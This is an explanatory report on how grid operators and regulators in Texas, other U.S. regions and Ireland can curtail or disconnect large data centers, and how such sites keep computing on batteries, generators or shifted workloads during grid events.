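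A large new customer would normally raise a cooperative's share of any firm load shed, but the order leaves these data centers out of the calculation for the two local cooperatives, Golden Spread and Greenbelt. That is fair, since the data centers should already be off the grid before firm load shed begins.

The conditions stay with the site if someone buys it from Ensign. Between three and five years after the order, the wind farm and Ensign must ask the PUCT to decide whether to extend, change or end the conditions. An association of power companies and the gas producer BKV had warned that terms like these would discourage future projects. PUCT staff replied that neither the association nor BKV had standing under the law, and the final order didn't address their arguments, according to Utility Dive.

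### Where the 30-minute limit comes from

White & Case and Latitude Media both describe the 30-minute limit, which isn't in Senate Bill 6, as a standard condition in the PUCT's rule. That would make it binding on every new data center that pairs with an existing plant.

The 30-minute figure more likely comes from the two Goodnight orders than from the rule. The Texas Register summary describes the rule as a set of criteria for ERCOT's study and steps for the PUCT's decision, with or without conditions. The plans Vegas and colleagues described allowed for sites that take anywhere from five minutes to an hour to respond. ERCOT also recommended 30 minutes specifically for Load Two, which would have been unnecessary if the rule already set that number.

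The PUCT could choose a different limit for another site. It will probably start from 30 minutes, which it has now used twice, but the Goodnight order already allows some variation. The operator can choose to commit to responding within ten minutes, which could mean that ERCOT calls on it less often. The next cases involve other kinds of plant. In spring 2026 the developer CyrusOne was seeking approval for a 760 MW campus beside a Calpine gas plant in Freestone County, and Amazon and Vistra have applied to pair a campus with the Comanche Peak nuclear plant.

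### Do the computers have to stop?

A data center that must disconnect from the grid can probably keep computing if it has another source of power. White & Case describes the duty as disconnecting fully from the ERCOT system. Before either order was issued, Latitude Media reported that a data center could comply by reducing its computing or by switching to backup power. ERCOT's procedures for alert level 2 give certain co-located sites the same choice.

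Utility Dive reports that Load Two must curtail by opening a breaker if necessary. That breaker has to be between the data center and the wiring it shares with the wind farm, because opening the main breaker at the point of interconnection would also cut off the wind power that ERCOT wants. Once the data center's breaker opens, the wind power flows to the grid, whether or not the computers keep running.

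The PUCT ruled out one substitute, known as "bring your own capacity", in which a data center keeps using the wind farm's power while batteries or generators elsewhere supply the grid instead. The ban concerns what the grid receives, so it doesn't seem to stop the data center from running on its own batteries or turbines once it has given up the wind power.

Chris Talley, a co-founder of GridTracker, concluded from the order that a data center of this type now practically needs full backup, enough to run off the grid for a meaningful period. He called this an "untested assumption". Backup for both Goodnight data centers would have to supply 2,100 megawatt-hours in a four-hour emergency, or 25,200 over two days. The campus is also getting 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines for another phase, but it is unclear whether the wiring would let them power Load One and Load Two as well.

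### A capped connection instead

Developers who dislike these terms may prefer the withdrawal-limited private use network, a category the PUCT approved in June 2026 as part of Batch Zero. According to White & Case, sites in this category have a firm cap on the net power they can draw at the point of interconnection.

A campus might have 500 MW of computers, 400 MW of new generators and a 100 MW cap on what it draws from the grid. The utility has to provide lines for only 100 MW, which should make the campus easier to connect. In return, the campus has to cover its own generator failures. If a 200 MW generator fails while everything is running at full power, the campus can't draw more from the grid to replace it. It has to start a spare generator, draw on batteries or reduce its computing by 200 MW.

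The cap probably wouldn't help a data center that pairs with an existing plant, because section 39.169 is a state law and ERCOT's market rules can't override it. If the campus uses new generators instead, it avoids the duty to return its plant's capacity to the grid. ERCOT could still have the utility cut off the 100 MW during firm load shed, but the other 400 MW of computing would continue if the generators can run steadily without the grid.

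## What can grid operators order outside Texas?

Texas could put its rules for large data centers into one state law because the ERCOT grid lies almost entirely within the state, which gives the legislature authority over both the grid operator and the utilities. Most other American grids cross state lines. FERC regulates their high-voltage networks and wholesale markets, while state commissions regulate utilities' sales to their own customers. In much of the Southeast, utilities run the grid themselves, without a separate grid operator.

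All of these grids can shed firm load. NERC's mandatory standards require the companies that run the transmission network to have plans for disconnecting customers manually in an emergency. This power covers all customers, including data centers, but the utility decides which ones to disconnect and may choose neighborhood feeders, as Texas utilities did in 2021.

Under a condition of connection, a site can get power only if it agrees that the operator or utility may cut it off in particular circumstances, often before other customers. The site may also have to install the equipment that makes this possible. Most of the recent changes outside Texas are of this kind, and they vary widely between grids.

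### Eleven sets of requirements

*Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (Zahedi, Anilkumar and Zamani, 2026) compares what eleven organizations ask of large customers. It draws on public utility handbooks, grid operators' guidance and proposed standards, and sorts the requirements into seven technical categories. Five of the organizations are grid operators: ERCOT, PJM, CAISO in California, MISO in the Midwest and SPP in the central states. The other six are utilities, some of which operate inside the grid operators' regions. A data center in northern Virginia, for example, has to satisfy both Dominion, its utility, and PJM.

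The organizations define a large load differently. The lowest threshold is 10 MW, which SPP applies to sites connected at 69 kilovolts. The Long Island Power Authority (LIPA) starts at 20 MW. The most common threshold is 50 MW, and the highest is 75 MW. A 60 MW data center would count as large on Long Island but fall below the usual threshold in Texas.

The table shows the comparison's findings on shedding and curtailment. It omits SPP because the comparison's summary of these powers has no entry for it.

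| Organization | Automatic shedding at low frequency | Curtailment | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEP | Yes | None listed | Steps between 59.5 and 58.5 Hz |
| Ameren | Yes | None listed | 10% at each of 59.3, 59.0 and 58.7 Hz |
| CAISO | Yes | Yes | Site must be able to curtail at any hour |
| Dominion | Yes | Yes | Site must disclose whether its backup generators or batteries could help manage demand |
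| Duke Energy | Yes | Yes | Automatic shedding must cover at least 30% of peak capacity |
| ERCOT | Yes | None listed | None given |
| LIPA | Yes | Yes | Site must reduce demand when the operator directs |
| MISO | Not necessarily at first | None listed | MISO can require relays later, at the customer's expense |
| PJM | None listed | Yes | Applies during supply shortages |
| Southern Company | Yes | Yes | Utility may also include the site in manual shedding |

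LIPA's automatic requirement is the most precise. If the frequency at the connection falls below 59.5 Hz, the site has 0.3 seconds to cut its demand by 17% of its maximum rating or by half of what it was drawing, whichever is less. A site rated at 100 MW would have to drop 17 MW if it were drawing 80 MW, or 10 MW if it were drawing 20 MW. At least half of the site's demand stays on the grid, since this kind of automatic shedding is designed to protect the frequency, not to shut a site down.

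The ERCOT row is misleading because it lists no curtailment provision. Senate Bill 6 lets ERCOT order sites onto their backup generators and requires utilities to have a protocol for curtailing new high-voltage customers. The row probably omits these powers because of the documents Zahedi and colleagues cite for ERCOT: a set of ride-through requirements, which govern how a site behaves during a brief disturbance, and a chapter on connecting large loads. The curtailment powers are mostly in the statute and in ERCOT's emergency procedures.

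PJM's row has a similar problem. The two PJM documents in the bibliography are about load forecasting, which would explain why the row lists no automatic shedding even though Dominion, inside PJM's region, requires it. A blank in the comparison is good evidence that a particular handbook lacks a rule, but it does little to show that a site is safe from disconnection.

Several of the organizations also limit how fast a site may change its demand. The limit is 10 MW a minute at Duke, 20 MW at SPP, LIPA, CAISO and Southern Company, and 30 MW at MISO. A 300 MW data center would need 15 minutes to ramp down to zero at 20 MW a minute, and half an hour at Duke's limit. These limits presumably do not apply in an emergency, since LIPA has both a limit of 20 MW a minute and a rule that can require a 17 MW cut in a third of a second.

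### Southern Company's discretion

Southern Company owns the largest electric utilities in Georgia and Alabama and a smaller one in southeastern Mississippi. It generates power, owns the transmission lines and balances supply and demand itself, so it doesn't need an instruction from an independent grid operator to cut off a customer.

The May 2026 version of its technical requirements for large loads on the transmission network allows it to put a site into any of three programs "at sole discretion," according to a summary by Zahedi and colleagues: manual shedding, automatic shedding at low frequency and automatic shedding at low voltage. Of the organizations compared, only Southern Company and CAISO have requirements for both kinds of automatic shedding and for curtailment.

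Unlike the Texas curtailment protocol, this discretion covers automatic relays as well as ordered cuts. But Texas utilities must have a protocol for each new high-voltage customer that isn't exempt, whereas Southern Company can choose whether to include a data center. The company has some commercial reason to be lenient with a customer that buys hundreds of megawatts, although a blackout would cost it far more.

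Southern Company also has rules that apply outside grid emergencies. The median change in a site's demand over four to six seconds should not exceed 1 MW or 1% of the site's maximum, whichever is higher. For a 500 MW data center, the limit is 5 MW. AI training can cause much larger swings because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, so a developer may have to add batteries or change how the computers run to comply.

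### SPP: early connection for sites that accept cuts

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) runs the grid in parts of 17 states, from northern Texas to Montana. Some data centers in Texas are therefore subject to SPP's rules and are not covered by the emergency provisions of Senate Bill 6.

SPP normally requires a utility or other transmission customer to have enough generation to serve its load. That generation often needs new power lines, which can take years to build. In January 2026, FERC accepted a faster study process for large loads (*Order Accepting Tariff Revisions, Subject to Condition*, 2026). In June, it approved conditional high impact large load service, or CHILLS, for sites that don't want to wait for the new lines (Utility Dive, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*, 2026).

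Suppose a utility wants to supply a 300 MW data center from a gas plant that won't be ready for four years. Under CHILLS, the data center can connect now and use spare transmission capacity. The service is *non-firm*, meaning SPP can cut it when the lines are congested or the grid is in an emergency. Once the gas plant and any necessary lines are finished, the data center moves to firm service and SPP loses this special right to interrupt it.

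CHILLS can last for up to seven years, so SPP has the most power over a site in its early years. SPP loses that extra power when the service ends, although it could still have the site cut off in a general load shed. SPP tells developers they can get connection agreements within 90 days in return for possible curtailment when the system is under stress.

The compliance company Certrec, in *FERC Approves SPP Non-Firm, Large-Load Transmission Service* (2026), says that FERC has encouraged other grid operators to look at SPP's approach as a possible template. SPP is also developing the Price Adaptive Load Service, a separate service for large loads whose owners accept curtailment.

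### PJM's plan and its rejection

PJM serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., and its territory includes the dense cluster of data centers in northern Virginia. It sought authority to cut off new data centers before other customers, but FERC rejected most of the plan.

PJM was concerned about capacity, which is generation that companies commit years ahead to have available when demand is high. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, PJM expected demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, 30 GW of it from data centers. Power Magazine reported that PJM's auction for 2028/2029 had left a shortfall of about 6,831 MW, even after counting new capacity that large customers were bringing themselves.

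In a January 2026 letter, PJM's board chose an approach it called "connect and manage." New large loads that didn't bring their own generation could still connect, but PJM would have them curtailed before it used emergency demand response. This was partly meant to shield residential customers from possible outages (PJM, *Board Directed 'Connect and Manage'*, 2026).

PJM filed a version of this with FERC on August 13 under a new name, Interim Resource Adequacy Service. The American Public Power Association's account of the filing describes how a cut would work:

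1. PJM sees that supply is approaching dangerously low levels and notifies the utilities.
2. It divides the required cut among zones in proportion to how much new large load each has without new generation behind it.
3. Utilities reduce that demand or transfer it, following whatever retail rules their states have set.
4. Only then does PJM call on customers who have sold it demand response.

If PJM needed to cut 1,000 MW and three zones had 3,000, 1,500 and 500 MW of large load without new generation, their shares of the cut would be 600, 300 and 100 MW. PJM would keep a registry of large loads, which states could use to decide which sites to cut, but it would not name the data centers itself. A site that was cut could accept or waive a credit for helping the grid.

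The word "transfer" suggests that, as in Texas, a site could have complied by moving to its own generators and kept computing.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, 2026, including the interim service and the rules for sites that bring their own capacity. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority, even though PJM had written it to leave retail decisions to them. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC also thought the curtailment plan might be discriminatory. Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that two small parts of the plan survived and that FERC had frozen PJM's emergency power auction ten days before the ruling.

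SPP's service also cuts off some data centers before other customers, and FERC approved it four months earlier. One difference is probably consent, since SPP's customers choose a lower grade of transmission service. FERC plainly has authority over transmission. PJM's plan would have put sites without new generation in the lower category whether or not they agreed. It would also have required utilities to bring enough new capacity to cover the combined peak demand of their new large loads, which comes close to dictating how they serve their retail customers.

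PJM hasn't gained the power to turn data centers away either. FERC denied a complaint by PJM's independent market monitor that sought to establish this power, pointing to other open cases where it could address the problem, according to RTO Insider. PJM can still order utilities to shed firm load, but a new data center without its own capacity doesn't have to be cut off first unless its state, utility or contract requires it.

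### Where federal authority ends

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. States keep authority over retail sales, local distribution and where power plants are built. A large data center involves both federal and state authority because it connects to the interstate network but usually buys its power at retail from a utility.

In an emergency, rules under FERC's authority can govern how PJM orders a utility to cut 500 MW, while the state can decide whether the utility cuts off a data center or 150,000 homes. A state that wants data centers cut first can change the utility's load-shedding plan or its terms for selling power to large customers. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) describes the October decision as leaving the issue largely to the states.

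The Department of Energy has tried to extend federal authority over connecting large loads to the grid, an area FERC had historically stayed away from. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a power in the department's founding law to direct FERC to consider new rules for these connections. According to White & Case, the department argued that connecting a data center directly to the interstate network is a critical part of transmission service and needs minimum federal terms. The department said this would not infringe on state authority over retail sales or the siting of power plants.

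FERC responded more narrowly on June 18, 2026, by issuing separate "show cause" orders to the six grid operators under its jurisdiction. Husch Blackwell's *FERC Issues Show Cause Orders to All Six RTOs/ISOs* (2026) lists them as PJM, SPP, MISO, CAISO and the operators for New York and New England. Each operator had to justify its existing rules for large loads or propose better ones.

The orders gave no one a new power to disconnect a data center. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that they did not prescribe particular rules or change any operator's tariff, the rulebook that sets its rates and terms. This caution may help explain why energy analysts told Bloomberg Law, in *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026), that the orders protected FERC for now from lawsuits over the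 reach of its authority. White & Case still see a weakness, because FERC relied mainly on evidence from a general rulemaking and may need evidence about each operator to force a change.

Major grid operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM suggested studying requests from large loads and power plants together in a single one-year review, as Howland reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026). Others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and clearer cost information. Faster studies would help data centers connect sooner but wouldn't by themselves make them easier to cut off. The flexible demand proposals matter more for grid operators' ability to cut off data centers, particularly if other operators copy SPP and offer early connection in exchange for interruptible service.

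### Data centers beside power plants in PJM

FERC has gone further with data centers that share a site with a power plant. On December 18, 2025, it found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because the rules for plants serving such customers were unclear and inconsistent. It ordered PJM to write new rules. A June 2026 order responded to objections and, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026), required further changes to the tariff.

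Whoever arranges transmission for a co-located data center must now take one of three services:

- **Network service** is the ordinary firm service for a utility's customers. A site can use an interim, non-firm version until the necessary grid upgrades are complete.
- **Firm contract demand** guarantees a fixed amount of power from the grid, and the site pays a penalty if it exceeds that amount.
- **Non-firm contract demand** is available only when the system has room, and PJM curtails it before firm customers.

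A 500 MW data center beside a plant that can supply 400 MW could buy the other 100 MW as firm contract demand and run at full power for as long as the plant does. Or it could buy the 100 MW as non-firm service, which might spare it expensive grid upgrades. PJM could then cut the 100 MW if the grid ran short. The data center would still get 400 MW from the plant, but it would have to find another source for the rest or reduce its computing by a fifth.

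Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* points out that non-firm service suits a data center that gets most of its power onsite. So the sites most willing to accept interruption will tend to be those that lose the least from it. Texas addresses this by requiring an existing plant that pairs with a new data center to make its capacity available to the grid in an emergency. PJM's three services limit only what a site takes from the grid, which gives the operator less control over a site with its own supply.

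### NERC's alert of May 2026

FERC also oversees the reliability standards that NERC writes, which apply even on the ERCOT grid. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, about large computing sites. Utilities and grid operators must report how they are responding, but the actions in an alert don't have the force of a mandatory standard.

Data centers can leave the grid when nobody wants them to. Zahedi and colleagues recount that in July 2024, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States led data centers drawing about 1,500 MW to switch to backup power, and the grid's frequency and voltage rose. An operator can prepare for this only if it knows how the sites' equipment will react to a fault.

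The alert lists nine kinds of information that grid companies are expected to collect from developers, including a site's demand in each season, how quickly that demand changes, and the site's protective equipment, onsite generation and purpose. Nine of the eleven organizations in the comparison already asked about onsite generation, but only AEP and Southern Company asked about the site's purpose. Even a full answer would probably reveal only that a site is a data center, not which AI system is running there.

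The alert doesn't create a right to disconnect anyone, but it could help an authority that wanted to stop a site's computing, because the authority would first need a record of the generators behind the breaker.

### Ireland's generation requirement

New data centers in Ireland must bring their own power supply to connect to the grid. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the network around Dublin had little room for more. In 2021 the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told the network companies to consider whether the local grid was already constrained, whether a new data center could provide generation or storage at least equal to its demand, and whether it could reduce its consumption when asked.

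The CRU's Large Energy Users Connection Policy of December 2025 now requires a new data center to provide dispatchable generation or storage, onsite or nearby, that matches the capacity it requests from the grid. The plant or battery must also take part in the wholesale market, where EirGrid, the transmission operator, instructs generators to raise or lower their output. The developer pays for the equipment, but EirGrid can use it to benefit the whole system. This goes further than the Texas backup order, which covers generators that cannot export power to the transmission grid.

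If a 100 MW data center has 100 MW of gas engines, EirGrid can respond to a shortage by running the engines at full power. The site then draws no net power from the grid, and its computers keep working. EirGrid has little reason to cut off the data center as long as the engines run.

If EirGrid did disconnect the site, engines on the data center's side of the breaker might keep it powered for as long as they had gas, provided the site could operate separately from the grid. Engines a few miles away with their own grid connection couldn't supply it, so the computers would stop once the site's batteries and any backup generators ran out.

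## What does a data center do when the grid tells it to stop drawing power?

A data center that has to draw less from the grid can slow or move its computing, run on batteries, or start generators. Data centers often combine these. For example, a site running on generators can postpone less urgent work to save fuel.

A data center's response depends on how much warning it gets. If a utility opens the breaker without notice, the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once, and diesel generators usually carry the load within a minute or two. The site can then run for hours or days before it runs short of fuel. With 30 minutes' notice, staff can start the generators and transfer the load before the site disconnects from the grid.

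| Response | Takes effect in | Can last | Demand it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing or moving the computing | Seconds to minutes | Several hours | 10–40% in field trials |
| UPS batteries | Milliseconds | Minutes | The computers, and sometimes the cooling |
| Large onsite battery | Under a second | Often one to four hours | Up to the battery's power rating |
| Diesel generators | Usually under two minutes | Hours or days, depending on fuel and permits | Up to the whole site |

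### Slowing or moving the work

Some AI work is easier to delay than the rest. People expect a chatbot to answer within seconds, so *inference*, the running of a finished model for its users, can't be postponed. A batch job, such as processing a large set of documents, can often be left until the evening. A training run can be paused if the software has recently saved a checkpoint, a copy of its progress, although expensive chips then sit idle. Data center operators can also lower the chips' clock speed, so that every job continues more slowly and uses less power.

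*Shift or curtail?* (Khanal, Roh and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a hyperscale data center, the kind the largest cloud and AI companies run, could give up roughly a quarter of its power for several hours in these ways. At a 400 MW site, that would free about 100 MW. The paper also cites field experiments that cut power by 10% to 40% for hours and responded to emergency signals within tens of seconds while protecting priority jobs.

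In one of these trials, a cluster of 256 AI chips in Phoenix cut its power use by 25% for three hours during peak demand and still met its service guarantees (Lu and Xu, 2026, *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage*). The trial is good evidence that the software works, but a cluster of that size probably draws well under a megawatt, so it is weaker evidence that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips could do the same. Lu and Xu also mention a demonstration at the 96 MW Aurora AI Factory, a joint project of the chipmaker NVIDIA, PJM and others, in which the site followed a power limit that changed over time.

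Data center operators can also send work elsewhere. During a winter peak in Dominion's territory, one demonstration cut power use at a Virginia site by rerouting part of a live inference workload to Illinois, and users saw almost no extra delay, according to Khanal and colleagues. Rerouting suits inference because each request is small and separate. Moving a large training run is much harder because it needs thousands of tightly connected chips to be free at another site.

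Software alone can't cut a site's demand to zero, because idle chips still use power. In the site that Lu and Xu modeled, idle machines draw 20% to 30% of their peak power, depending on the type of work they normally do. The whole site draws 1,268 MW at its peak. By the model's formulas, it would still draw about 330 MW with every chip idle, including cooling and electrical losses, so pausing all the work would cut demand by about 74%. To cut demand further, the staff would have to switch machines off or power them from another source.

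### Batteries

A battery's running time in hours is its stored energy in megawatt-hours (MWh) divided by the load in megawatts, provided the battery can deliver enough power to supply the full load.

UPS batteries store little energy for the load they supply. A 100 MW site with 10 MWh of UPS batteries can run on them for six minutes, which is enough time to start the generators. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes two common battery designs. One uses central units of 2 to 5 MW, and the other puts units of 3 to 4 kW in the computer racks. A third design uses a flywheel instead of a battery. When grid power fails, the flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine to it.

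The computers may also need to stop before the batteries run out. They produce so much heat that a site could overheat within minutes if its UPS powers the servers but not the cooling.

Grid-scale batteries are much larger and usually store enough energy to supply power for hours. A battery rated at 100 MW and 400 MWh could run a 100 MW site for four hours. At a 1,000 MW site, it could cover only a tenth of the load for four hours, because it can't deliver more than 100 MW.

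Lu and Xu gave their simulated site a battery that stores 300 MWh and delivers at most 200 MW, about 16% of the site's peak demand of 1,268 MW. The model normally keeps the battery 90% charged and never lets it fall below 30 MWh, so after losses it could supply 200 MW for about 68 minutes. Backing up the whole site at peak demand for four hours would take about 5,070 MWh, roughly 17 times as much storage.

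The simulation tested how such a site might cope with a grid operator that limits its power in real time. Every 15 minutes, the site requested power, and the operator granted the full amount or less. The site couldn't see the state of the power lines, so a learning algorithm had to predict when the operator would grant less than requested. Lu and Xu ran the simulation on a standard test network with market data from New South Wales, Australia.

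A simple strategy with a fixed safety margin led to curtailment in 9.1% of the intervals. The learning algorithm reduced this to 2.8%, mainly by requesting less power before the grid came under stress. It slowed batch jobs first, running them at 68% of full speed when demand was high, compared with 90% when demand was low. Training of the largest models slowed from 97% to 81%, and inference followed user requests. The largest training jobs still completed 98.1% of their target.

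On the most stressed simulated day, the operator cut the site's request by up to 65 MW, leaving it with about 804 MW. The battery supplied up to 125 MW, and its charge fell from 270 to 144 MWh during the main event. This was a fairly mild test, since the site never lost the grid and the deepest cut that day was about 7% of its request. The simulation is decent evidence that a battery and good scheduling can absorb shallow cuts, but the same battery would be far too small for a complete disconnection.

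A data center that leaves the grid also needs a way to control its own voltage and frequency. Most battery inverters, which turn a battery's direct current into alternating current, follow the grid's voltage and frequency, so they have nothing to follow once the breaker opens. A *grid-forming* inverter sets the voltage and frequency itself, so it can keep a site running as an island.

In *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions*, Abudyak, Alizadeh and Sun (2026) simulated disconnecting a data center with eight 5 MW battery units from the grid. The batteries took over without interruption, and voltage and frequency stayed within their limits. The simulation covers only seconds, and the paper gives the batteries' power rating but doesn't state their energy capacity, so the results don't show how long the site could have kept running. They caution that measurement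 noise and communication delays could make a real switch less smooth.

### Diesel generators

For anything longer than a few hours, most data centers depend on diesel. In the conventional hyperscale design that Abudyak and colleagues describe, each pod, or block of computers, has its own transformer, diesel generator and pair of UPS systems. Designers also add spares. Under N+1, a group that needs ten generators has eleven, so one can break down without stopping any computers. Under 2N, it has twenty.

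Fuel is the main limit on how long a data center can run on diesel generators. A gallon of diesel contains about 40 kilowatt-hours of heat, and a large generator turns a little over a third of that, about 14 kilowatt-hours, into electricity. A site that uses 100 MW, cooling included, therefore burns roughly 7,000 gallons an hour. If its tanks hold 336,000 gallons, it can run for about 48 hours.

After that, the site depends on deliveries. A tanker truck carrying 7,500 gallons would power the site for a little over an hour, so it would need about 22 trucks a day. A 1,000 MW site would need about 224 a day, or one every six and a half minutes.

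In February 2021, some Texans were without power for four days. In an outage that long, the 100 MW site would have needed 45 truckloads of fuel for the last two days, delivered on icy roads and probably in competition with hospitals and waterworks. A four-hour emergency would take 28,000 gallons, about a twelfth of what its tanks hold.

Air permits can further limit how long generators run. If a permit allowed each generator 100 hours a year, with no exception for emergencies, a four-day outage would use 96 of them and leave four for the rest of the year, including routine tests. A site with spare generators could rotate them and run somewhat longer, but even having twice as many as it needs (2N) would only double the total hours.

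A data center with diesel generators can keep running almost normally through a short disconnection, but one lasting several weeks would probably force it to stop most of its computing. Running at 100 MW for thirty days would take about five million gallons of diesel and 720 hours of permitted generator use.

### Northern Virginia in 2024 and 2026

Large numbers of data centers have already disconnected from the grid without being ordered to, and kept running. The clearest cases are in Northern Virginia, in Dominion's part of the PJM grid.

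On July 10, 2024, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW switched to backup power after a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's protection system disconnected it within a fraction of a second, then tried several times to reconnect it in case the fault had cleared. Each attempt caused another brief fault. In all, there were six faults in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds, and each lowered the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal.

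NERC found that no utility equipment had disconnected the data centers. Their own controls had done it.

A UPS normally returns the load to the grid once the voltage recovers, but the controls at many of the sites also count disturbances. Typically, after three voltage dips within a minute, they transfer the site to backup as a precaution against an unreliable grid, and it stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. On July 10 the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load then dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours.

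This is the best available evidence that a large group of data centers can keep working without the grid. UPS batteries would have run down long before the sites returned to the grid, so generators must have powered most of what was still running. But all the measurements come from the grid's side of the meter, so some computers may have stopped without anyone outside noticing.

A larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when part of another 230-kilovolt line pulled free from its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had caused it to overheat. Again, the line tripped and tried to reconnect. According to PJM, data centers then left the grid in two waves, the first of 2,970 MW and the second of 1,099 MW. The first wave contributed to the second because losing so much demand raised the voltage, and the controls at other sites reacted.

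Early accounts put the loss at about 3,000 MW. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) still gives that figure, which seems to cover only the first wave. The later estimate of about 3,800 MW comes from *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a set of slides from PJM and Dominion. It fits PJM's measurements, which show total demand falling from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in about a minute. The two waves add up to more than that, perhaps because some sites had returned before others left. Dominion's demand fell by 22%.

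The grid's frequency rose to 60.092 Hz, and PJM reduced generation, bringing supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes. According to Dominion's preliminary findings, the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. PJM called the event the largest transfer of this kind it had experienced. A similar event in February 2025 involved about 1,500 MW.

These events are discouraging for anyone trying to stop the computing. About 3,800 MW of demand left the grid without warning or preparation, and the sites' equipment handled the transfer automatically. With notice, the sites should manage at least as well. But neither event lasted long enough to test fuel deliveries or permits.

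### ERCOT's 28 events

Texas has had more of these events, but they are weaker evidence that computing continues. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT told the PUCT large computational loads had tripped 28 times since the start of 2023, by at least 100 MW each time.

Many of the cryptocurrency mines in the 24 events that Gravois listed reduced their draw only partly. In Central Texas, the affected mines' combined demand fell by between 17% and 67%, and it fell most after faults on all three phases of a line. In Far West Texas, several mines repeatedly dropped to zero. There is no evidence in the data that generators took over. A mine loses only some income when it stops, so it has much less reason than a cloud or AI site to pay for backup, and most of these machines probably just switched off.

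The Texas grid is also more sensitive to such losses. The July 2026 loss in Virginia was more than twice as large as the December 2022 loss in West Texas, but the frequency rose less than half as much because PJM is part of the much bigger grid that covers the eastern United States. Per megawatt lost, the frequency rose about six times as much in Texas.

It could therefore be dangerous in Texas if data centers drawing a few gigawatts disconnected at the same time. Ricardo de Azevedo, the chief technology officer of ON.energy, told E&E News that losing 2.6 GW at once in West Texas could take down the whole region. His company sells backup systems that stay connected through disturbances, so he has a commercial interest in the issue, but ERCOT shares the concern. In *Large Electronic Load Ride-Through Requirements* (2026), Gravois warned that events like these would grow with the number of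 large sites and could destabilize the system's frequency and voltage.

### The Texas ride-through rules

On July 9, 2026, the PUCT approved ride-through rules that require large computing sites to stay connected during what ERCOT's *Trending Topic Ride Through* (2026) calls brief, normal disturbances in voltage or frequency. The rules took effect on August 1 and apply to sites that received ERCOT's approval to start drawing power on or after November 15, 2025.

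Under these rules, a site can't switch to backup power at every small dip. Its equipment has to tolerate voltages and frequencies within a specified range. After a fault, its demand has to return at a controlled pace, since a sudden return can also disturb the grid. A data center might comply by changing its UPS settings, replacing controls that count voltage dips, or installing batteries that protect the computers while the site stays connected.

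A site that fails faces no immediate penalty. It has 90 days from ERCOT's request to investigate and report the cause, another 90 to write a plan, and 180 to carry it out. The process could take almost a year, or longer if ERCOT grants an extension. But ERCOT can order off a site that poses an imminent risk to the grid, and keep it off until the owner shows that the site complies.

Unlike firm load shed, this power applies to one particular site and doesn't end when the shortage does. The site could run its generators during the order, within its permits, but getting through months on diesel would be much harder than getting through an ordinary emergency.

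Industry groups disputed the PUCT's authority. The Data Center Coalition argued that Texas lawmakers had deliberately kept retail customers outside ERCOT's control. Texas Industrial Energy Consumers made a similar argument and added that ERCOT lacks the expertise to set requirements for complex manufacturing equipment. These rules don't affect the group's members, but its lawyer told E&E News that it would sue if such rules ever did.

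R. Floyd Walker, a lawyer on the PUCT's staff, answered that the agency could rely on authority the legislature had delegated to it. He compared the rules to standards for home wiring, which affect homeowners without regulating them. The comparison only partly works, because a wiring code doesn't usually let the power company keep a house disconnected after a fault on the company's own lines. But a 1,000 MW data center that trips off might endanger the grid, unlike a house.

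The other dispute was about cost. The Texas Blockchain Council, which represents cryptocurrency companies, put dedicated batteries at more than $1.6 million per megawatt, according to Utility Dive. That would be more than $480 million for a 300 MW site. Its director later told E&E News that complying with the rules would cost $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt, or $150 million to $300 million for the same site. Both estimates come from opponents of the rules, and a data center that already has a suitable UPS might pay far less.

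National rules are likely to follow. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the July event that data centers were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants, whose inverters used to trip off during minor disturbances. It adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

FERC has ordered NERC to file a first set of mandatory standards for large computing sites by December 31, 2026. These will cover connection requirements and data for grid models, but not minimum ride-through, which NERC expects to address in 2027. NERC's draft rules would require owners and operators of sites of at least 50 MW, connected at 100 kV or more, to register with it. According to Henry, a draft NERC paper recommends the Texas rules as the starting point for a national requirement.

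Ride-through rules are meant to keep data centers on the grid, so they don't make it easier to shut one down. They may even make the sites more robust, because a battery that helps a site stay connected through a voltage dip can also help it leave the grid smoothly when a utility opens the breaker.

### Why curtailment rules encourage full backup

Offers to connect data centers earlier if they accept curtailment are based on the assumption that the grid has spare capacity for most of the year, so a new data center would have to cut back only in the few hours when demand peaks. The AI Energy Management Alliance, which companies including Google, NVIDIA and Emerald AI launched in September 2026, claims that flexible sites could add about 100 GW to the existing American grid.

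Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) found in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* that cuts to a site's power would be very deep when they came, although the total energy the site would have to give up looks tiny. Johnson and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the power industry.

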